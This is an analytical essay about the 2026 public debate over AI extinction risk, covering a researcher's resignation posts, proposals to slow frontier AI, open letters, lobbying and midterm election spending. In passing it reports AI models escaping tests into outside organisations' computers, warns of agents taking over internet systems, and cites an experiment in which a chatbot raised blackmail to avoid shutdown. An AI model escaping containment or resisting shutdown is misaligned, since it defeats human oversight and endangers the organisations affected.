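| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Anthropic | The labs are "gambling with our lives" | Over 100 million within days, 173 million by 25 September |

These figures count views, and one person can account for several, so they don't show that the posts "reached more than 100 million people overnight", as Huamani wrote. The counts also cover different lengths of time. But correcting for both problems could not close the gap of roughly 28 to 1 with Leike. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, which overstates the similarity. Leike was complaining about one company's priorities, while Coxon wrote that people at two companies think their product might kill everyone. Still, Geoffrey Hinton, who was far more famous, had said much the same as Coxon in 2023.

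People who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon in public. By the next morning, Nolan (2026) had reported on two of them in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was "correct". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A third colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

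This is good evidence that Coxon described his colleagues' beliefs accurately, and it made the story hard to dismiss as one young man's opinion, but it is weaker evidence that the beliefs are true. As *The Next Web* noted, Hubinger was personally estimating the chance of something that has never happened, and other serious researchers put that chance close to zero. People also repeated his number carelessly. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, gave it as a forecast for "this decade", which moves the deadline about six years earlier.

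Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reported that Coxon also gave up money by leaving two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, when the company was preparing to go public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion. That is strong evidence that he was sincere, and evidence against the charge made in 2023 that such warnings are advertising. He told *Axios* that he had nothing to gain by raising Anthropic's valuation, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. The posts already had more than 115 million views when *Axios* broke the news about his lost shares, so that news can't explain why they took off.

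The recent incidents probably mattered more. When Hinton left Google, he had to ask people to imagine an AI system acting against its makers' wishes. By September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their models had broken out of tests and into other organisations' computers. But the July letter drew no comparable reaction, even though it came out only a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the incidents can't be the whole explanation either.

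Lichtenberg emphasises anger about data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI. Several polling organisations found that public opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, just as Sharma was resigning. By September, 77 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity prices. Governors in Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, had moved to pause or restrict construction. In April, *Anti AI sentiment is rising and its starting to turn violent* (Nolan, 2026) had reported on the mood after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's house.

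Coxon wrote nothing about electricity or data centres, so the link has to be indirect. *AI populism's warning shots*, from jasmi.news, suggests one. It uses "AI populism" for the view that out-of-touch billionaires are forcing AI on a public that doesn't want it, and counts local campaigns against data centres as one form. Someone who already held that view would recognise Coxon's complaint that nobody should launch such a gamble "from a private company's Slack", its office chat program.

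The least flattering explanation is an availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People judge how serious a danger is partly by how easily it comes to mind, so each repetition of a fear makes it more believable to the next person, even without new evidence. A cascade can start with something trivial, such as a large account sharing a post at the right hour. Lichtenberg adds that a cascade can spread a true warning as well as a false one, so Coxon's audience is no reason to believe him more or less than Sharma.

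Johnston writes instead of a "preference cascade", in which people start voicing a view they already held privately once they see others do so. The organisers of the extinction statement had hoped for this. The two processes look the same from the outside, since in both everybody is suddenly talking about extinction. Polls from before September somewhat favour Johnston's version, because majorities of Americans had said since 2023 that they worried about such things. But nobody can rerun September without Hubinger's reply or the break-in, so any ranking of the causes is partly guesswork. Judging by the order of events, I think the incidents and the colleagues probably mattered more than the shares.

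### The missing documents

Forlini (2026) writes in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that she realized how far the posts had spread when a friend who covers arts for a local news outlet asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". Forlini thought Coxon had given her nothing to base an answer on. He had published no emails or screenshots, named no project that anyone could shut down, and given no example of a leader ignoring a warning. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", which she expected to lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg of *Puck* said Coxon was not a whistleblower, because he had revealed nothing about either company that wasn't already public.

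Krietzberg is right, and the word "whistleblower" in the *Axios* headline is wrong. Coxon told *Axios* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners".

How much the missing documents matter depends on the claim. Coxon's most startling claim was about what his colleagues believe, and colleagues confirmed this under their own names, which is the best evidence for it. Documents would have helped support his claim that the companies behave irresponsibly, though some evidence was already public. Nolan reported that OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, a month after it disclosed the break-in, while its chief scientist was writing that he favoured a slower pace. That supports the word "racing", but it doesn't show that anyone skipped a safety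 check.

Forlini's other complaint, that Coxon didn't say what anybody should do, is unfair. Coxon didn't draft a law or say whom to call, but he named pacing agreements between labs and a possible temporary ban on improving AI models, and such a ban is a specific idea.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", though his remark did not commit him to any action. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg thought the response was faster and more bipartisan than the response to any earlier warning.

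On 12 September Dario Amodei, who had told people that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that took its title from the July letter. He wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been speeding up the development of the next AI since the summer, and progress might outrun anyone's ability to control it. He had also concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that a group of equally disobedient but more capable agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that such a group might take over computers across the internet within 6 to 12 months.

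The plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Banks already work with resident supervisors in this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for the others.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would need government support to be legal.
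3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

He insisted that pacing did not mean halting training. He and Coxon seem to agree about the danger, but Coxon was willing to consider a ban on improving models and objected to private companies making the decision.

Amodei also explained that he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. He said that studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair answer for laboratory research, but it is less convincing for the pause letter signatories' other requests, such as shared safety rules and outside auditors. Neither required a capable model to study, and Amodei was now urgently asking for both.

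In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to his having so much power over the response. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and about to sell its shares. That is a good reason to want somebody other than the leading firm to set the pace, though it doesn't make slowing down a bad idea.

In November, Amodei moved some way towards this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and audits, the resident evaluators, a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and pacing itself.

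### Subscribers sue over a slowdown

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis responded favourably to Amodei's first essay on the day it appeared. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind those products. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their argument that rivals cannot legally agree to compete less, and that the leaders had publicly agreed that progress should be slower than competition would make it. The plaintiffs argued that subscribers would therefore get less for their money. They cited the July letter as a sign that the coordination had begun months earlier, and sought to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

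The plaintiffs objected to what they called a "shortcut", a private agreement in place of each firm's own responsibility. According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they did not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, considered the danger real and said AI "could kill us all" if powerful companies controlled its safety through deals among themselves.

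The case depends on whether there was a deal. Three executives praised an essay by a rival, who had written that some kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need the government's help. That seems more like a proposal than an existing agreement, though a court would have to decide. Still, the suit shows that the antitrust worry an OpenAI employee had raised in July was a practical one.

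### The October letter from computer scientists

In mid-September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House on voluntary safety measures, with no formal way to enforce them. Many researchers wanted more than the accord offered. *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that more than 100 experts signed a letter asking for independent oversight of the leading companies. On 13 October a larger group published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which has 420 signatories.

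They made three recommendations. Organisations that build or test models capable of cyberattacks should contain them far more securely, starting by disconnecting them from the internet. Governments and experts should set up an international body to standardise good practice and record containment failures. Companies should have to report each failure to that body, which would eventually make the failures public. David Lie, a Toronto professor who signed, told BetaKit that the drafters had consulted people in both AI and computer security (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

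The organisers listed the signatories alphabetically, beginning with Nael Abu-Ghazaleh of the University of California, Riverside, but reporters named Hinton and Bengio first. The scientists asked for a body that sets standards and keeps records, and wrote nothing about enforcement. Some reporters described a more powerful body. BetaKit's headline calls it a "regulator", and Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) describes it as enforcing standards.

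Reuters ended its report by noting that Yann LeCun had not signed the letter and regarded the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures. His diagnosis is one of two that the letter itself offered, though readers would naturally take it as the opposing view. The scientists wrote that one could see the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", or as a sign that the models' goals had gone wrong, and they asked for work on both problems. They did not mention extinction. LeCun may have had other reasons for not signing.

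### "What better way to create demand"

The replies to Coxon had started much earlier. On 10 September, two days after the posts, Jensen Huang told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. The headline of Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* applied his remarks to "AI fears" in general, though the words Axios quotes are about cybersecurity.

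The theory that AI companies issue warnings to sell their products had some basis. In late August, OpenAI and Anthropic were among more than 100 signatories of a letter about AI-assisted cyberattacks, which could soon threaten hospitals and other organisations, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. OpenAI had also released a model for cybersecurity work in the spring, so readers could fairly ask what the letter's signatories were selling. But the break-in at Hugging Face was real, and the theory fits Coxon badly because he had just given up his stake in one of the companies selling AI. Huang also has a commercial interest, because he sells chips. Erik Gordon, a business professor, told *Axios* that Huang was "talking his own book" and was also a genuine optimist.

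President Trump went much further on Monday 14 September. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) quotes him as denying that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World" and that robots would be "marching into our Cities". He compared the fear to warnings about climate change. Neither Coxon nor Amodei had predicted marching robots. For the warnings to be a hoax, someone would also have to know they were false. Hubinger, for example, would have had to publicly invent a 10 percent chance of extinction while his employer was preparing to sell shares.

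*"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump also asked a better question, which was why the heads of AI companies would want the government to regulate them. Andreessen had answered it in 2023 with the analogy of Baptists and bootleggers, and Karpf asked a version of it from the other side of politics that same week.

Partisan outlets focused more on the president than on the danger from AI. On the right, *‘Deviants’ foul play’* (Kovacs, 2026) ran under a headline in which Trump "shatters" the fears as a scam like "Russia collusion". On the left, the *Daily Beast* ran *Trump Launches Jaw-Dropping AI Conspiracy Theory Self-Own* (2026). Both headlines took sides on Trump and gave no information about AI. The parties themselves were less neatly divided, since Cruz was frightened and Trump's own White House was collecting safety promises from the companies.

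### "Doomers" and effective altruists

By 2008, members of internet forums who expected the end of cheap oil to bring down civilisation were already using the word "doomer". It spread in arguments about AI around 2023, when Dan Hendrycks and Andreessen, who were on opposite sides, both used it.

Even people who worry about AI have used the word "doomerism" to distance themselves from others. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Amodei wrote in January 2026 that doomerism had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and that its language was often "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". By September he was complaining that people accused Anthropic of it. Business reporters now use such labels almost casually. Lichtenberg's headline refers to an "AI doomer moment", and The Information published *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*. Coxon told *Axios* that "the word doom is kind of silly".

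The label "doomer" lumps very different people together. Critics apply it to both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide halt, and Amodei. When a critic published *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, a reader on the forum LessWrong objected that there was no single doomer movement with a single strategy that could fail.

Many of the attacks in September were on effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them have concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is a good way to do this. The White House shared a post from a Pentagon account declaring that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". A year earlier, Zeff (2025) had already reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that David Sacks of the White House and Jason Kwon of OpenAI had both suggested that some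 AI safety groups were acting in their own interest or on behalf of hidden billionaires.

### Johnston's 10,000 posts

To find out who was pushing this message, Tyler Johnston used AI tools to search X for keywords, collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts spreading it. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including claims that effective altruism was a "doomer cult", that AI safety was tied to the "woke left", and that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. Another was criticism of METR, the non-profit that had investigated the Hugging Face break-in and that Amodei had named as a possible resident evaluator. People had long made versions of these arguments, but Johnston found that each became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned.

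Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the AI industry or the government. They included Andreessen's firm a16z, the political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, the White House, and the *All-In* podcast, which has links to the administration. Johnston concluded that the critics, who accused safety advocates of running a paid influence campaign, were largely running one themselves. He also found frequent posters with no known industry ties, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and a few on the left who dismiss the safety warnings as industry hype.

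Johnston is a party to this dispute because he runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that monitors AI companies and the kind of organisation these accounts attack. He searched for accounts that promoted a certain message, so he can show that industry figures were prominent among them, but not what share of all the criticism came from people with a commercial interest. He also did not compare these accounts' posts with an equal sample from safety advocates, who were also very active that month and some of whom also work for funded groups.

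The simultaneous rise in all nine lines of attack is weak evidence of coordination, because Coxon's posts were the biggest AI story in years and people who had never spoken to one another would have started arguing about them on the same day. Matching wording would be stronger evidence. In January, Johnston's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (2026) reported suspicious similarities in posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep advanced chips from China. His findings for September support the narrower conclusion that people with a financial or political stake in light regulation wrote many of the posts, often without readers knowing about that stake.

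### Who pays the safety groups

Johnston concedes that "a large number of well-funded groups" are working to draw public attention to AI risk, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. The critics have a point, because much of the money for AI safety research and advocacy has come from a few very rich people, above all Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic. When a think tank, a campaign group and a university centre give a reporter the same warning, they may look like independent sources even if one donor funds all three. Donors can also influence which risks get studied, a complaint AI ethics researchers had been making since 2023.

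Funding can't explain everything the critics attribute to it. Coxon lost money by resigning, and most of the 420 scientists who signed in October have university posts. A donor's motives also don't determine whether a model can escape from a test. But funding matters more when a group asks for power as well as attention. Amodei's plan would put evaluators such as METR permanently inside every frontier lab to judge whether companies keep their promises. Before any government makes that compulsory, it would be reasonable to ask who chooses the evaluators, who pays them, and whether any of that money comes from people who own shares in the labs.

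## Paid advocacy and the 2026 midterm elections

Both sides also spent money to help elect candidates. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted for a new House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. It was the first general election that groups devoted to AI tried to influence. These groups worked mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates.

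### The committees and their donors

The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. It favors light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state AI laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. NOTUS also lists the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity as donors. Leading the Future passes most of its money to two affiliates, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

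Its founders were copying the cryptocurrency industry. Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that a crypto super PAC called Fairshake built a huge fund before the 2024 elections and used it to punish candidates who wanted strict rules and reward allies in both parties. If the threat of punishment works, most politicians keep quiet and the committee never has to attack them.

The main opposing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its central non-profit, Public First Action, received $40 million from Anthropic, and Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. The network also has an affiliate for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes the technology critic Molly White, who thought the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition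 between OpenAI and Anthropic".

Two newer committees had less to do with that rivalry. Guardrails Alliance draws on tech workers and two teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together is led by Democratic campaign veterans. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) calls them "AI Populists" because they are more concerned about who controls AI than about the technology itself. They spent mostly against candidates, hoping to make politicians afraid of accepting help from the industry.

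In September, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after a revolt by OpenAI employees. Some of those employees were giving to the other side. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) names an OpenAI researcher among the donors to pro-regulation campaigns. Leading the Future evidently helped to create this opposition. The article also quotes Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a crypto investment fund and started donating because he feared that a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" would frighten candidates into silence.

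### How much each side spent

Gage took her totals from a tracker of federal filings run by the news site Transformer. By 6 November, it showed that committees on the industry's side had spent $27.9 million and the safety and populist committees had spent $44.4 million. The committees that wanted more regulation had therefore outspent those that wanted less by roughly three to two, the reverse of what most observers had expected a year earlier.

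The industry figure is probably too low. In mid-October, Transformer's own *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) put spending by Leading the Future and its affiliates alone at $28.4 million, and the network kept spending after that. The tracker listed $3.2 million from the network in South Carolina's Senate race, where Stan reports $4.8 million. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) counted a total of $79 million from AI committees, $6.7 million more than the tracker. Even if the industry spent that entire difference, its opponents would still have spent more on federal candidates. The committees' post-election reports, not due until 3 December, may change the totals.

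White also sorted the money by party and found that $50.2 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. Both networks supported candidates from both parties, so these amounts are not the totals for the two sides, although the figures are similar.

These counts cover only federal races. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that more than $20 million in AI money, mostly from Meta and Google, had gone to state races by August. There was also spending on campaigns that named no candidate, and by groups such as Innovation Council Action, which David Sacks backed and which files different reports from a super PAC. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies, executives and investors much higher, at over $180 million. It treats these donors as one "Big AI" spending to get its preferred policies. That suits the center's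 argument for ending unlimited donations, but the total combines money from Anthropic and Andreessen, who were spending to promote opposite policies.

### Advertisements that left out AI

Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 of the networks' online video campaigns and found that they often did not mention AI. Voters who saw them could easily have missed what the dispute was about. In Utah, Think Big told Democrats that Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's movement. In Texas, American Mission promoted Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future paid for both messages. Public First's affiliates likewise praised a Republican and a Democrat in Texas in terms that suited each party's view of Trump.

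The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in April that most advertisements by these committees did not explicitly mention AI, and linked this to polls showing that most voters were sceptical of it. A committee that wants lighter regulation has little reason to raise the subject with voters who want more. Public First's avoidance of the subject is more surprising, since most voters agreed with its position, but its advertisements were meant to win seats, and its consultants may have thought Trump was a better subject for that purpose.

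The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, was running. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Think Big attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a software company that works for the immigration enforcement agency ICE, although Bores said he had left because of that work. Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's donors, co-founded Palantir. Jobs and Democracy responded that "right-wing billionaires" thought they could buy the seat. Both messages appealed to fears Democratic voters already had, and neither depended on voters having an opinion about testing AI models.

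Other advertisements did deal with AI or data centres. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that in Kansas, a pro-industry group called Alliance for a Better Future promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit". In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and state governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. This campaign was much bigger than anything the AI committees paid for, and it usually dealt with a data centre's effects on the nearby town.

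### Who won

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future had kept one supporter of regulation out of Congress, but the winner also supported it. Public First lost the race it had spent the most on. Bores told Sledge that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI". That may be true, but as the defeated candidate he had a reason to want to believe it.

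In November, Democrats won control of Congress, and journalists drew quite different conclusions about what that meant for AI. Politico wrote that "AI doomers won". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) emphasised anger about data centres. *‘There Is One Fight’* (Koebler, 2026) described voters as rejecting "tech oligarchy", and *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) focused on wasted money.

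The case that the doomers won is based on the committees' records. All six candidates whom Tomorrow Together opposed lost, and so did all five whom Guardrails Alliance opposed in the general election. Gage describes this as "11 for 11", but both groups opposed Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, so the total is ten people. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans.

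The table groups by party the candidates Gage names and two others Leading the Future backed. It leaves out the safe seats where Leading the Future put most of its general-election money.

| Committees | Republican candidates | Democratic candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (backed) | 4 lost | 1 won, 1 lost |
| Public First (backed) | 4 lost, 1 won | 4 won |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together (opposed) | 9 lost | 1 lost |

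The candidates' party predicted nearly all of the results, with Democrats winning and Republicans losing. The committees' positions on AI were a much weaker predictor. Public First supported candidates from both parties because they favoured safeguards, but its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, against a Republican backed by Public First, and Moskowitz won.

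Results also varied widely among committees that had nothing to do with AI. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) calculates that the main super PAC for Senate Republicans put only 3 percent of its $345 million behind winners, while one of its Democratic counterparts put all of its $281 million behind winners. These percentages do not measure how effective the advertisements were.

The result in California's 34th district is more interesting because party can't explain it. Guardrails Alliance opposed a sitting Democrat, Jimmy Gomez, whom Leading the Future had supported, and he lost to Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist. Industry money may have become a liability, as Guardrails Alliance argues, or voters in a left-wing district may simply have preferred the more left-wing candidate. Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, reports that the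 group had $1.2 million to spend against Gomez and two Republicans, so its campaign was not enormous.

Supporters of strict AI laws won important seats. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in San Francisco with help from Public First. Abdul El-Sayed, who called AI "the existential crisis of our time" and wanted to ban superintelligence, won a Senate seat in Michigan. Their victories show that candidates can take such positions and win, which was less obvious in 2023, though their positions on AI may not be why they won.

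The results also don't establish that voters rejected Leading the Future, because most of the roughly $10 million the network spent on the general election went to safe seats. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. White writes that crypto and AI committees support near-certain winners partly to reward loyalty and partly to improve their success rates. By her count, safe bets made up 61 percent of the contests in which they spent money but only 18 percent of the money. After an election like that, a committee can truthfully advertise a high success rate even if its opponents are right that it lost nearly every race that mattered.

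Leading the Future backed Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who was likely to win and had co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. The network seems to have cared at least as much about having friends in Congress as about their views.

### Votes about data centres

The clearest votes against the industry were local. According to Gage, voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures across ten states, nearly half of them in Ohio. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, placed conditions on companies seeking tax breaks. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

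A measure usually reaches the ballot because residents are already unhappy, so these 41 places are not typical of the country. But Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans also opposed data centres in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life.

None of this is a vote on whether AI might escape human control. People can welcome a data centre for its tax revenue, or object to living beside one, whether or not they believe that superintelligence will kill everyone. Opposition to data centres and concern about AI risk can still help each other, because a town that blocks a data centre makes it harder to train larger models, whatever its residents' reasons.

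Exit polls don't separate the causes either. Gage reports that 56 percent of voters told NBC that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, a high share for a subject that barely figured in elections four years earlier. But the figure combines the two subjects, so it doesn't show how many people were thinking about catastrophe, electricity bills or their jobs. It also doesn't show which party the subject led them to support. A better poll would have asked about each worry separately and compared the answers of people who switched parties.

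The election is therefore good evidence that data centres are unpopular and that being seen as friendly to the industry had become risky. The evidence that "AI doomers won" is weak, unless "doomers" includes everyone who dislikes the industry.

### Paying for videos

Safety groups also paid people to explain the danger. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, Andrea Miotti, head of the British non-profit ControlAI, describes a "massive awareness gap with the public". ControlAI's own YouTube videos received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a creator got 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the science channel SciShow got 1.8 million.

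The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported experienced creators for eight weeks, on the condition that 60 percent of their posts were about AI's effects on society. These effects could include job losses as well as extinction, and one fellow, Janet Oganah, said she mostly covers work. The fellowship apparently did not influence the opinions that fellows expressed.

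Creators who accept sponsorship don't always share the sponsor's view. Hank Green, who hosts SciShow, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", but his audience still saw an episode on a subject that ControlAI had paid to bring up. In media researchers' terms, the group was buying salience (attention to the subject), while Green kept some control of the frame (how the subject was presented).

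The creators' own incentives may distort the message more than the sponsors do. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot raised the possibility of using blackmail to avoid being switched off. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", which he based on a detail deep in the research paper. The video then reached 10 million views. Newspaper editors, whom no sponsor was paying, had treated the open letters in much the same way.

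The industry's side also hired creators. According to WIRED's report *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers*, Build American AI, a non-profit tied to Leading the Future, paid lifestyle influencers to praise American AI and later to present Chinese AI as a threat. One of them, Melissa Strahle, told her 1.4 million Instagram followers that AI "lets me focus on what matters most". She labelled the video as an advertisement but did not say who had paid for it.

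The two efforts are hard to compare. ControlAI and the institute chose which figures to give the newspaper, and a view count doesn't show how long people watched or whether they changed their minds. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that Build American AI had received $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025, but Build American AI's other donors and its payments to creators are unknown.

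### Hidden donors and hidden suppliers

American law requires super PACs to name their donors but lets non-profits of the kind both sides use keep theirs secret. Leading the Future is itself a super PAC, so anyone can look up what Andreessen gave. Public First Action is a non-profit, and the public knows about Anthropic's $40 million because Anthropic announced it.

Sledge reports that Anthropic gave Public First Action money on the condition that it not be used on elections. By Koltai's figures, the non-profit gave over $24 million to its three super PACs, and without a list of its other donors, outsiders can't tell whether that included Anthropic's money. Even if Public First Action obeyed the condition, a large gift for other work would free the rest of its budget for campaigns. Transformer also noted that Public First presents itself as fighting "Big Tech" while its only disclosed donor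 is a frontier lab.

Leading the Future was less open about where its money went. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising the Intercept's investigation, reports that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which makes it hard to see who received the money. A watchdog group argues that this breaks federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to the Intercept.

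Neither kind of secrecy does much harm to voters who never look at the filings, but the committees' names mislead everyone. People who see an advertisement paid for by "Jobs and Democracy" or "American Mission" can't tell from the name that the money came from people arguing about AI.

### Money for journalists

Donors have also funded journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism publishes Transformer and funds fellows who work at other news organisations. Its donors include the Future of Life Institute, which organises many of the open letters that such journalists cover. Critics in the industry accuse safety donors of buying alarming coverage of AI. The center answers that donors have no say over stories, and the newsrooms that host its fellows edit their work.

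That safeguard deals with donors asking for changes to an article, but it can't rule out subtler influence. People who already worry about AI may be more likely to apply for a fellowship or be chosen for it, and a newsroom that gets a free reporter to cover AI safety will probably publish more about it. To test this, a researcher would have to compare a newsroom's coverage before and after a fellow arrived with coverage at similar newsrooms without fellows. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

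Transformer's election coverage is at least a small test of its reliability. Hashim and Irwin wrote that Leading the Future was "in dire straits", and credited their own site's reporting with some of the staff anger that led Brockman to withdraw his $25 million. A publication with money from one side had therefore helped to damage the other. But Brockman did withdraw the money, Transformer's spending totals come from public filings, and it also criticised Public First's spin. On this record, readers have more reason to be careful with its predictions and adjectives than with its facts, but they should still know who funds it, as it told them when it covered the superintelligence statement.

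The AI industry also has financial ties to the media. The *Inquirer*'s article on paid creators, which seems to have originated at the Washington Post, discloses that the Post has a content partnership with OpenAI. The article states that most AI experts see "no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the entire species", without naming a survey. Reading this as a favour to OpenAI would be a poor inference, since the same article quotes a former OpenAI employee who thinks safety advocates are "too cozy with AI companies". One sentence can't show that a contract changed a newspaper's coverage, any more than one alarming headline can show that a fellowship did. Testing this would again require a comparison with newspapers that have no such deal.

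Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the big technology companies, makes a more serious accusation. It says that Leading the Future was behind a website made to look like a news outlet and run by Republican lobbyists, where AI bots posed as reporters to look for damaging material about safety advocates. The research came from the Midas Project, Tyler Johnston's organisation, and both groups oppose Leading the Future. If the groups are right, this was worse than funding a real newsroom, because the people answering questions did not know whom they were talking to and no editor limited the donor's influence over the story.

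Merve Hickok, who runs the non-profit Center for AI & Digital Policy, told the *Inquirer* that the influx of money had polarised the field. She said policymakers now saw AI safety as something to embrace or resist, at a time when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention. Her organisation had asked regulators in 2023 to stop new GPT releases, so she was unlikely to be speaking for the industry.

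## What studies of news coverage find, and whether there are two sides

Critics of AI news usually make one of two complaints. Some, including many AI ethics researchers, say reporters repeat whatever the companies tell them. Others, often in the industry, say reporters amplify predictions of doom. Researchers can partly test both complaints with content studies, which collect many articles and sort them by fixed rules. But the newest articles in the main studies date from October 2024, so the studies don't include coverage of the superintelligence statement, the letters of July 2026 or Jacob Coxon's resignation.

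### From product news to warnings

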